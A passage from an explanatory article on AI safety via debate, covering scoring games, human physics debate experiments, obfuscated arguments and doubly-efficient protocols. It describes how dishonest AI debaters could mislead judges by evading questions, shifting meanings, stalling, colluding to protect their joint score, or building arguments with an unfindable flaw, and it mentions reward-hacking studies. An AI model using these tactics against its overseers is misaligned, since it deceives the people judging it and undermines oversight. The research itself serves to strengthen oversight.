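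This assumes that a flaw exists and that the opponent can show it to the judge. One commenter pointed out that these are separate assumptions, since a judge may understand a simple description of a flaw without seeing that it applies to the argument. The opponent may also be unable to find the flaw, for example when a huge count of primes is wrong by one.

### A game that lets debaters concede

Demski proposed a game to go with the assumption. One side makes a proposal, then the two sides take turns until they have nothing more to say or the game stops at random. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement seems to defeat the previous one. If it does, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets no points for that turn.

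In his example, someone asks how to spend a $100 bill they found. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking doughnuts to work instead. The judge is convinced, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first then points out that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The judge is convinced again, and the second AI concedes. Both finish on −1, although the first won the argument. Every successful rebuttal lowers their combined score by 1, so two honest debaters do best to agree early.

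The penalty is 2 points because a smaller one would encourage a losing debater to keep lying. Suppose a lie always convinces the judge at first, the opponent can always expose it, and the game has a 10% chance of stopping before the opponent replies. With a 1-point penalty, the lie would be worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, slightly better than conceding. With a 2-point penalty, it would be worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points.

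The same penalty makes it risky to expose a lie. Let *p* be the chance that an honest refutation convinces the judge, and *q* the chance that the liar then defeats it with a false reply. Ignoring later turns and the chance that the game stops, refuting the lie is worth *p* − 2*q* points on average, and conceding is worth 0. To be worth making, the refutation must therefore be more than twice as likely to succeed as the lie told against it. If *p* is 80% and *q* is 30%, the honest debater gains 0.2 points on average by refuting the lie. If *q* is 50%, it loses 0.2 points and should concede. Once the refutation has convinced the judge, the liar must have less than a 50% chance of winning her back, which Demski later called "a pretty high bar".

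A debater deciding whether to attack a true statement faces the same calculation with the roles reversed. The attack is worthwhile only if it is more than twice as likely to work as the honest reply that would expose it. Demski thought that even a moderately reliable judge could start a trend towards honesty, because refuting lies becomes safer when few debaters risk a false reply. But the trend can also go the other way, since lying becomes safer when few debaters try to refute lies. Lies also vary in difficulty, so for the argument to work in general, the easiest lie must be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation.

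This puts a number on "harder to lie", but the scoring determines that number. With a penalty of *k* points, the refutation would have to be more than *k* times as likely to succeed as the false reply. A penalty of 1.2 points would still deter the liar in the example above and make refuting lies less risky, but it would leave little room for error if opponents sometimes missed a lie.

### What the judge has to take on trust

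Demski uses the extra turns in this game to correct a judge who makes mistakes. In the PSPACE theorem, the judge never errs, and extra turns let the judge settle harder questions. In Demski's example, a person wants the shortest route through a list of cities but approves any route the AI describes as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distance. The person is able to check it, and will do so once the opponent points out the trick.

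Demski had raised a related worry in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020). Paul Christiano answered that when nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume its author could have defended it. This makes sense if the debaters are already skilled. Early in training, though, many unchallenged statements will be false, and Demski didn't want judges to pretend otherwise. In his game, the judge considers each statement on its merits.

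A commenter objected that if the judge can't rely on unchallenged statements, debate will almost always give bad answers to questions whose full explanation would be enormous. Demski replied that he claimed success only for questions with short explanations, such as a route whose length anyone can add up. For harder questions, he suggested saving a trained debater and letting the judge consult it while training the next one.

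### The case for keeping the game zero-sum

Vojtěch Kovařík, who had studied feature debate with Ryan Carey, also saw debate as a way to expose hidden flaws but argued that it must stay zero-sum. In a passage Demski quotes, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

Suppose a debater has an even chance of winning, and pointing out a flaw raises it to 55% unless the judge gets confused, which happens 10% of the time. If confusion counts as a draw, worth half a win, pointing out the flaw is worth 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, so the debater does better by speaking than by staying silent, which is worth 0.5. If both sides lose when the judge is confused, speaking is worth only 0.495, and the debater does better by hiding even a fatal flaw. Kovařík warned that almost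 any departure from a zero-sum game gives debaters a reason to protect their combined score. He recommended imagining them as greedy and extremely clever people, and being wary of any rule that would give such people a conflict of interest.

Kovařík assumes that the opponent sees the flaw and asks whether the opponent has a reason to point it out. Refutation also requires such a reason, which zero-sum scoring automatically provides. Demski accepted that the objection applies to his game if debaters can always find a convincing false rebuttal. The game then resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2, and a sensible player leaves as soon as possible. He hoped to avoid collusion by training debaters to consider only the judge's next verdict and the opponent's next reply, so that they couldn't stay silent now in return for the opponent's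 silence later.

He also saw an advantage in letting both sides be honest. If developers had a tool that detected lying inside a neural network, they could penalise every lie in his game. In a zero-sum debate where one side has to defend the worse answer, the same penalty might prevent that side from playing.

### Does a true answer always have a checkable argument?

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, first argued in the comments on Demski's post that the proposal assumed more than it appeared to. "Factored cognition", which the post's title subtracts from debate, is the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. In a weak version, every correct answer has a tree of subquestions, and a person can check the smallest subquestions and each step that combines them. Shah thought this weak version followed from Demski's assumption, as long as debaters can find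 the rebuttals. To build the tree, you take the correct answer, add the best objection to it, add the reply that defeats the objection, and continue until nobody can object.

Demski disagreed, because a judge has no way to check that an objection is the best one. He also offered a counterexample. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and no surviving evidence shows this. "Fish" is then the correct answer to what he ate that day, but no tree of checkable steps supports it, and an opponent can fairly reply that the debater defending it has given no argument. Shah agreed that debate wouldn't produce "fish" and said the answer to hope for was that nobody can tell. He had been treating an answer as honest if its supporting arguments eventually leave no room for a rebuttal, and an answer can meet that standard without being true.

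So even if every bad argument has a rebuttal, a true answer may still lose for lack of a good argument.

Demski and Shah also disagreed about whether a liar has to engage with the honest side's argument. In Demski's example, one debater proves that 2 + 2 = 4 by splitting the sum into 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The other says that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When asked which step of the honest argument is wrong, the liar says there must be a mistake somewhere, and asks which step of its own argument is wrong. If the debate follows the liar's argument, each false sum rests on another false sum, and the chain never reaches anything the judge can check. Shah preferred rules that make each side attack a particular claim by the other. If liars still steered debates into their own endless arguments, the judge could follow both sides' arguments in parallel, with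 twice the work.

### When true statements have convincing rebuttals too

Demski had assumed that every bad argument has a good rebuttal. Shah asked what would happen if every good argument also had a bad rebuttal that convinced the judge. Every statement, true or false, would then have an effective rebuttal. Nothing in the game would distinguish honesty from dishonesty, so no way of scoring the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only stable strategy. Shah expected that either the first debater would say anything it liked and the second would concede, or the last speaker would win.

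Demski's scoring leads to the first of these outcomes. The second debater would gain a point for an honest rebuttal and then lose two, so it doesn't challenge the lie. Under zero-sum rules, it would at least have a reason to object.

If every chain of rebuttals runs out of false replies before the debate ends, the honest debater always has the last word, and honesty is the only stable strategy. This condition demands a lot of a human judge. Another commenter imagined a debate in which one side argues for 10 minutes, the other needs 20 to explain the mistake, and the replies take 40 and 80. These four turns would take two and a half hours, and the judge might find each of them convincing.

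Demski accepted most of this. He added a note to the post saying that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring. He wrote that if a liar can keep arguing forever, the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play under any scoring. He also recognised that he had been relying on false rebuttals being hard to find, but an argument about equilibrium needs them not to exist, because players at an equilibrium already know every lie that would work. He thought this problem also applied to ordinary debate, which made him somewhat less confident in debate as a whole.

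The weaker assumption could still matter during training. AI systems learn through many small adjustments, and a debater that is used to honesty might never become a good liar if its first clumsy lies always lose. Demski offered this as the best defence of his original view, but thought it would be hard to become confident in the assumptions behind it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses the gap by requiring developers to show that training had come close to an equilibrium and that the system rarely makes mistakes there. The sketch also assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough.

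### Did human reasoning evolve to win arguments?

Demski thought it safest to assume that a convincing argument against almost anything exists somewhere among all possible strings of text. How much this matters depends on how well human judgement withstands a determined search for such arguments. Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, was fairly optimistic. He found it plausible that explicit reasoning evolved mainly to win arguments, as the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier argue. People still use explicit reasoning to do science, so perhaps debate can also lead towards the truth even if its incentives are imperfect.

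Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that the evolutionary claim "seems obviously false". He reasoned that the first person able to appreciate a new and better kind of argument couldn't persuade anyone with it, because nobody else would find it convincing. The ability might even make it harder to guess what would persuade others, so it must have spread because it was useful for something else. He added that if arguments were only a means of persuasion, the ones people find convincing wouldn't help them build a spaceship.

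Ngo agreed with the last point and clarified that, in his view, reasoning developed through a contest between speakers trying to persuade and listeners trying to tell better arguments from worse ones. This answers much of the objection, but it makes the analogy with debate depend on how well the listeners judge arguments.

In his second comment, Yudkowsky argued that people can recognise good arguments only up to a certain "intensity of search", because human judgement evolved to cope with persuaders of human ability. Suppose that a judge's rating of an argument is its real quality plus an independent error, and that the errors have ten times the variance of the quality. If she rates an argument 11 points above average, then on average 1 of those points comes from quality and 10 come from error. Top-rated arguments are still better than average, but most of their apparent merit is error.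 If the errors vary more for some kinds of argument than for others, a wider search tends to select the kinds she judges least accurately.

Ngo agreed with this and gave it as a reason to want debate, which might let people evaluate more complex arguments than they could alone. He expected debate to fail eventually too, but hoped it would first help researchers find a better method. In Yudkowsky's example, a person rates a single AI's sentences, with no opponent to point out errors. An opponent helps if an honest reply can correct the judge's mistake, but the liar can search just as hard for a false answer to that reply. Another commenter suggested having people judge one step of an argument at a time, as in a mathematical proof, so that no single judgement becomes more complex as the question gets harder.

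Ngo's case therefore relies on debaters who can find flaws and judges who can recognise them. To help with both, he suggested letting AI debaters make predictions as well, noting that people debated for thousands of years and learned little except in mathematics until they also began to test predictions. He also thought that debate could help prevent disasters just by exposing catastrophic proposals, which should be easier than finding the truth about every subtle question. This view is close to Armstrong's original hypothesis.

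### Explaining Fortnite to someone from 1800

In 2022, someone taking an AI safety course spent about five hours writing a list of doubts about the limits of debate, posted it, and then revised it as Shah replied. In the post's thought experiment, you travel back to 1800 and try to convince a stranger that you played the video game Fortnite that morning, while an equally well-informed opponent denies it. The author at first thought that you would have to explain electricity, computers and the internet, and prove every part of the story, while your opponent would have to defeat only one part.

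Shah explained that the opponent must choose one part to attack and can't switch later. If the opponent attacks electricity, the argument might end with the question of whether two balloons repel each other after you rub them on your hair, which the stranger can test. The author accepted this correction. As in the holiday debate, it relies on the opponent choosing the strongest objection.

The author had also worried that a simple false explanation is easier to give than a complicated true one, as in popular arguments for tariffs. Shah replied that the opponent only has to name one false consequence of the explanation, which the liar must then defend. The author found this plausible for a careful judge, but less so for the general public. A later reader wasn't fully convinced by the Fortnite correction, because some mathematical concepts take a long time to explain and a judge who doesn't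 know what a claim means may not be able to follow its refutation. The reader hoped that telling the judge one relevant property of the concept would often be enough.

The author's last doubt was about a case where accepted physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The liar can argue from textbooks, while the honest debater seems to need a whole new theory. After talking to Shah, the author decided that the honest debater could first point out inconsistencies in the old theory and then introduce the new one gradually. They agreed that debate depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Shah accepted that the liar would have the advantage in a short debate about this physics question.

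## Debates between people on physics problems, and flaws nobody could find

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested whether an honest person can show a non-expert what is wrong with a bad argument. People who understood some physics debated physics problems in front of people who didn't. Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to escape refutation, so the researchers rewrote the rules to stop them. They then found a kind of argument that none of their rules could handle.

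### Skilled debaters and lay judges

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. It stays the same, because the floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same weight. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions like this, which attentive judges often get wrong but debaters can understand thoroughly. One debater defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout, and the other defended a clearly worse answer.

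The team first planned to show written debates to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They would have compared how accurately workers judged after a debate and after a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. But debates didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The team decided small statistical differences weren't worth measuring until honest debaters had a clear advantage, and set a target of 90% correct verdicts.

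Barnes and colleagues don't report how many debates they ran or how often the honest side won. They played most of the debates among themselves, looked for ways a liar could win, and changed the rules. Their work is therefore good evidence that certain dishonest tactics exist, but not of how often those tactics succeed.

In August 2020, Barnes advertised for outsiders who were good at physics and deception and thought they could beat trained honest debaters. The judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. Barnes and Christiano write that, to qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard. Their account of this later work also describes tactics but gives no win rates.

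### Rules against evasion and shifting meanings

In the early debates, people wrote whatever they liked, and liars avoided awkward questions. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The liar pretended not to understand what "density varying" meant and replied with a different question. Judges lost track of which questions the debaters had answered, and the debaters often just repeated their most persuasive points.

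Reading more closely might not have helped the judges. In a 2021 interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes compared the judge to someone listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. The listener can't tell which supposed mistake to look into, but the physicists can.

The team therefore switched to recursive debate, which repeatedly narrows to a single disputed subclaim. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, and the opponent objects to some of them. The claim's author can accept or contest each objection. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A liar who ignores the objection now loses, because nothing else is under discussion.

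This gave liars a new way to stall. A liar who sometimes got to choose the next subject could keep choosing the same harmless question, and the debate would never reach anything the judge could decide. The team responded by deducting a small part of a debater's score for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can take several deductions and make up the points by winning. A liar who uses their choices to attack sound claims never finds a flaw, so they don't get those points back.

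Recursive debate also made it harder to answer a misleading argument made up entirely of true claims. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often divided a problem up in an unhelpful way and then said only true things about the parts. The honest debater had to dispute one claim, but none was false. The new rules added a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything both sides had said in that round. The honest debater could choose to continue the debate on that question and explain why the dishonest debater's true claims didn't support the conclusion.

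Ambiguous words caused more trouble. Suppose that the ice with the air bubble is floating in a tub filled to the brim. The liar says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase, but only by the volume that the air used to occupy below the waterline. It could also mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement would have to increase for water to spill, and it doesn't. The liar switches to whichever meaning suits the step under attack. The liar's opponent couldn't reliably explain this to a judge in 250 characters, the limit for a set of objections.

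The team's answer was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which step is now under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it always says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it always says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the honest debater quotes two that conflict. The rules let debaters ask each question about ten times. A copy that chose between two meanings by coin toss would give the same answer all ten times only about once in 500 attempts.

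Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination also raises the theoretical reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions for which every true "yes" has a witness, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. In the halving argument for PSPACE, Alice has to state everything in a computer's memory at the midpoint of a calculation. If the memory is too large to write down, she can describe it only vaguely and change the details later. With cross-examination, Bob can ask saved copies of Alice about any single bit, which in effect commits her to every bit.

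The human debaters could not save copies of themselves, so they needed other methods. One was to replay the debate from the ambiguous statement whenever an answer surprised the opponent. Another was to bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

For AI systems, Barnes and colleagues were more worried about training. A dishonest debater would want its copies to agree with one another but be unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never converge.

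### One false step in a thousand

In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes believed that, ignoring friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

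Barnes and Christiano later described a class of such arguments, which they called obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the argument is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the faulty step. A short example from formal logic shows how this can happen.

Suppose F is false and both debaters know it, but the liar has to defend it. The liar picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "A implies F". If both claims were true, F would be true. In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the liar's claims must be false, but neither debater knows which, because that depends on whether A is true.

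The liar can defend each of these claims by splitting it again, using two more statements, B and C, whose truth is equally uncertain. With ⇒ for "implies", there are now four steps, and exactly one is false:

| If A is | and | the only false step is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

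The steps have this awkward form so that there is only one flaw. If the liar defended A with the simpler pair B and "B implies A", B might be false even when A was true, giving the opponent a second flaw to find.

Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 steps, of which one is false. A debate follows only one half of each split, and the honest debater has to guess which half contains the flaw, so the debate reaches the false step once in every 1,024 debates on average. In the rest, the judge sees a true step and the liar wins.

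Telling a lie in an argument like this also takes far less work than refuting it. The liar has to produce only the ten splits on the path that the debate follows, whereas an opponent who wanted to be certain of finding the flaw might have to check all 1,024 steps. Ten more splits would raise that number to over a million.

The counting debates described earlier have the same weakness. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly over short ranges and only estimate over long ones, but who know one large total. Suppose both know that there are 78,498 primes up to a million and can count primes exactly in any stretch of about a thousand numbers. The liar claims eight too many and, each time the range is halved, splits the excess evenly between the two estimates, which are slightly uncertain anyway. Ten halvings lead to one of about a thousand short stretches. If the estimates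 are good, only about eight of those stretches end up with a false count, so an opponent who has to guess will find one less than 1% of the time.

In a physics debate, a judge wouldn't accept an arbitrary statement as A. But Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments from relevant-sounding claims for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They knew of no easier way to find the flaws than to look at every step.

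Three of the four conditions for an easy refutation hold here, but the opponent can't find the flaw. Both debaters know that a flaw exists, and if somebody pointed to the false step, the judge could recognise it and the liar would have no good reply. Matching the debaters' abilities through self-play doesn't help, because it only prevents the liar from knowing something that its opponent doesn't, and this liar doesn't know where the flaw is either. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the liar can state every step precisely without contradicting itself.

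### Why the judge can't just distrust long arguments

If the honest debater has a long argument that F is false, the liar can say that it contains a hidden flaw too. When the debaters narrow the dispute to a single step, one says the step is certain and the other says it has a small chance of being wrong. The judge will find every step they check correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step correct if it is obfuscated. Even a judge who checked 100 of the 1,024 steps at random would miss the false one about nine times in ten.

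The earlier example of the liar who claims that RSA-2048 is prime makes this problem look easier than it is. The honest debater there relies on a proof that a primality test works. A mistake in that proof would be fairly easy to find, so if nobody can find one, there probably isn't one. Barnes told Filan that the proof also isn't very long, and one reader of the post asked why the judge couldn't check all of it. Barnes and Christiano thought the dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

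The judge could refuse to believe any long argument in which one mistake would be fatal. This would stop liars from winning with obfuscated arguments, but honest debaters sometimes need arguments of this kind too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics. Each had around 30 claims before it was half written, and many of those claims could each have undermined the whole argument if wrong. To side with the honest debater at the end, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably an unreasonable requirement. Even 99% might not be enough, because if an argument needs 30 claims to be true and each independently has a 99% chance, the chance that all are true is only 74%.

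Another possible warning sign is that an obfuscated argument isn't the reason anyone believes the conclusion. But an honest debater can't always give its real reasons either. An experienced physicist may see the answer at once with a shortcut that works, then have to build a longer argument for a judge who has no grounds to trust the shortcut.

One reader suggested separately debating whether an argument looks obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the honest debater's reasons may come down to experience. Someone who has solved many mechanics problems may sense that an argument about energy will be simpler than one about forces without being able to prove it. Barnes said in the interview that an argument about mechanics might look "a bit fishy" for this reason. But Barnes wouldn't know what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics, just as a lay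 judge wouldn't in most subjects.

### From PSPACE to MA

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could check any answer supported by an argument whose individual steps a person can understand, even if the whole argument was exponentially long. They knew that real debaters wouldn't have the unlimited computing power that the theorems assume, but they thought a trained system might represent a huge argument in some compact way of its own and pick out the small part the judge needed to see. They now considered this too optimistic. They wrote that with debaters of limited computing power, we can essentially trust only the conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

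If the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, the class of problems debate can decide shrinks from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and gives Arthur a proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time, can choose at random what to check, and must reach the right verdict with high probability. MA is therefore like NP with a checker who can use randomness. This is close to what a debate with a single statement can decide, so later turns no longer add much.

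In the comments, a reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole argument in language the judge understands before the debate starts. The honest debater could then read the liar's argument, find an unsupported sentence and quote it. The reply was that this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it works only for arguments short enough to write out in full. Debate was originally attractive because nobody would have to write out the whole argument.

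Debate could still be useful within this limit. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the debaters can write everything out, a model trained to imitate a human judge can read every step. This would let people check arguments much too long for them to read, provided the arguments are small compared with the computation used in training.

Longer arguments can also be safe if they are robust, meaning that they reach a wrong conclusion only when many of their steps are wrong. If at least a tenth of the steps were false in any argument that reached a wrong conclusion, a judge who checked 22 random steps would find a false one about 90% of the time, however long the argument was.

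Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is short or robust enough. An expert often has good reason to be 90% confident but can't write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. For such knowledge, they turned to other methods meant to make what a model learns from data trustworthy, instead of having the model defend each answer in a debate.

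### How general is the problem?

There is only weak evidence that people can construct obfuscated arguments about almost anything. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of them, "eyeballed them" and concluded that someone who practised could get good at it. Barnes added that this shouldn't be enough to convince other people. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". An outside expert might have spotted mistakes that the team missed.

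Irving and colleagues had already recognised that the best play might require impossible amounts of computation. Barnes and Christiano added that liars seem able to create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language, and on questions whose answers both debaters know.

Barnes was less sure of this by 2025. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented a protocol designed to withstand obfuscated arguments. In a comment on the post, Barnes found it plausible that the general method for constructing such arguments fails under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might also have used the wrong tactics. They could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that a single mistake would have mattered less.

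Barnes also drew a new lesson from the factoring example, which is that debaters can find flaws more easily in some arguments than in others. A debater who understands number theory can quickly tell whether a proposed step in the proof about the primality test is correct, so it would know where to look for a flaw. Nobody has a similar understanding of where the factors of RSA-2048 lie. If a protocol could tell these two situations apart, the judge could trust long and fragile arguments in which the debaters would have noticed a mistake.

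There is little evidence from language models on any of this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, describes obfuscated arguments as an area of active research. Irving wrote that year that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. The experiments also tended to test other things. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debaters can read a story that the judge can't see, so the honest side's main difficulty is to convey what the story says, not to deal with a flaw that neither debater can locate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used mathematics problems with known answers to test whether debaters learn to give wrong answers that please the judge.

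In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on the protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving had proposed. The models settled into strategies that exploited their opponent's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful, rather than learning to argue truthfully. But both debaters began as copies of a model with only about a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and they answered reading comprehension questions. The result shows that this kind of training can fail with weak models, but not whether a strong model can build an argument whose flaw an equally strong opponent can't find.

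Irving hoped for datasets designed to answer that question, and for more debates between people. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage closely with each debate, and wanted success to mean that they almost always reach the right answer, not just that they do significantly better than without a debate. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, proposed asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible only to the debaters. A liar could then offer a correct proof that isn't the one in the book. The honest debater would have to explain why a textbook author would be unlikely to choose it, which is a matter of mathematical taste and may be hard to justify step by step.

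## Protocols that make the honest side write everything out

An obfuscated argument works because it has more steps than the honest debater can check. In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only arguments that a debater can write out and check in full. For those arguments, they prove that an honest debater can beat any liar, no matter how much computing power the liar has.

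### A requirement in place of a claim

The conference slides of Brown-Cohen and colleagues list four challenges for the 2018 theory. The first three are that human judgement is noisy, that it is expensive, and that real debaters have limited computing power. The fourth is "It should be harder to lie, than to refute a lie". The word "should" makes the 2018 claim a requirement for the designers of a debate: the honest strategy must defeat every dishonest one, however much computation the liar uses.

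The honest strategy also has to be practical to compute. The 2018 theorem allowed rules under which an honest debater could win only by trying every possible solution to a problem, which no real system could do. In a "doubly-efficient" protocol, both the honest debater and the judge can do their work in a reasonable time.

The formal definition applies to yes-or-no questions. Whichever answer is correct, the debater arguing for it must have an efficient strategy that wins more than half the time against every opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee that it is "easier to tell the truth than to lie". However, their definition sets how often honesty must win and limits the effort it may take, without measuring how hard it is to lie. A lie may take no effort at all under this definition, as long as it usually loses.

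### One wrong line in two thousand

The method starts from a set of instructions that a person could follow, given enough time. Some steps are mechanical, such as adding 1 to a total. Others need human judgement, which the theory treats as a black box, meaning that anyone can ask it a question and get an answer, but nobody can see how the answer was reached. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what people would say, and they may lie about those predictions, but the judge can ask real people.

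Suppose the question is whether most of the 1,000 clauses in a contract favour the landlord. The instructions are to decide whether each clause does and keep a running total. Alice says yes and writes out all 2,000 lines, one judgement and one total for each clause. In fact, only 480 clauses favour the landlord. Bob works through the contract himself and points to the first line where his answer differs from hers. They agree on every earlier line, so the mistake must be in that one. The judge checks only that line, by doing one addition if it is a total or asking somebody about the clause if it is a judgement.

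Unlimited computing power doesn't help Alice here. She has to write down every line before Bob replies, and if her final total is false, at least one line must be wrong. She can make one large error in the addition or misjudge 21 clauses, but Bob checks every line. If she is honest, there is no error for him to find. All four conditions for an easy refutation hold, as long as Bob can predict human judgement accurately. If he can't, he may challenge a correct line and lose.

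The table gives the resources the protocols need for a computation that takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory. The length of a question put to people is *l*, and *K* measures how much small errors can affect the answer. All entries omit constant factors.

| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the computation repeatedly | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | A fixed number |
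| Writing out every step | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | A fixed number |
| Writing out every step, with noisy human judgement | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

The honest debater does only slightly more work than answering the question without a debate would take. The number of questions people must answer doesn't grow with the length of the computation, so developers could train debaters on very long contracts without paying anyone to read them. After training, the debaters still debate each question, but nobody judges the debate. Users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so they depend on Bob having learned to find mistakes. Training may not find the good honest strategy that the theorem guarantees exists.

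The debaters can also write the instructions themselves. Alice then writes out a plan for answering the question, an argument that the plan is sound, and the results of carrying it out. If no sound plan leads to her answer, Bob can expose a flaw in whatever she offers. If one does, the theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has it, so it doesn't cover an honest debater who is right but can't find a plan.

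These guarantees require somebody to write the whole argument down. Debaters with unlimited computing power could settle a dispute about a computation of 2<sup>300</sup> steps in 300 rounds of halving, but here Alice would have to write 2<sup>300</sup> lines. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that a powerful AI system may reach an answer quickly without leaving a written record that a person could check. A physicist's shortcut or a good forecaster's hunch might be an example. The researchers leave open whether some other model could handle such cases while keeping the honest strategy efficient.

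### When people disagree about a step

People often disagree about whether a clause favours the landlord. The noisy version of the protocol handles this by treating human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person, so each step has a probability instead of a fixed result. As in the caffeine studies example, Alice states each probability, she and Bob jointly draw a random number to pick the outcome, and Bob can stop the debate if he thinks a probability is wrong.

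As before, small errors in many steps must not add up to a large error in the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a survey that asks a whole population a yes-or-no question. Slight errors in the probabilities hardly change the average answer, but whether the number of people who say yes is odd can depend on a single person, just as the stairwell lamp depended on every switch. The researchers consider it almost meaningless to ask noisy human judges such a question, with or without a debate.

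The published constants require precise estimates even when *K* is 1, the smallest value the proof comfortably covers. If Alice says that 75% of people would call a study flawed and Bob stops the debate, she wins only if the judge's estimate is within a sixth of a percentage point of hers, so the judge needs the 20 million samples mentioned earlier. The honest debaters need even more precision because they have to be right at every step. In a debate of 1,000 steps, each would sample about 50 million predicted answers per step, or 50 billion in total. A model that could state an accurate probability directly wouldn't need to sample.

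The honest side also wins less reliably than in the version without noise. The theorem guarantees that it wins at least 60% of the time if the computation gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time. Holding the debate about 40 times and taking the majority verdict would raise this to roughly 90%, the target that Barnes and colleagues set for debates between people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean with slightly different constants, so any doubts about it concern its assumptions.

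One of those assumptions is that human judgement, averaged over people, is the standard of correctness. If nine people in ten misread a clause the same way, the protocol rewards the debater who predicts the misreading. The slides list this problem as future work, alongside obfuscated arguments, because debaters may seek out questions that people systematically get wrong.

### How much the judge has to read

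Besides asking one person about one clause, the judge in the contract example must read which of the 2,000 lines Bob pointed to, which takes 11 bits. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count everything the judge reads. Their result of log<sub>2</sub> *m* + 3 bits for a calculation of *m* steps comes from the same idea of writing everything out.

For example, if the stairwell lamp had a million switches, reading 25 bits would be enough, but Alice would have to write several million lines.

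The PSPACE proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, but the method doesn't always need it. When the debaters can do a calculation themselves, such as counting switches, Alice only has to write it out and Bob only has to check it. So the open question about debaters with limited computing power concerns harder problems, where Alice may not be able to work out what to write.

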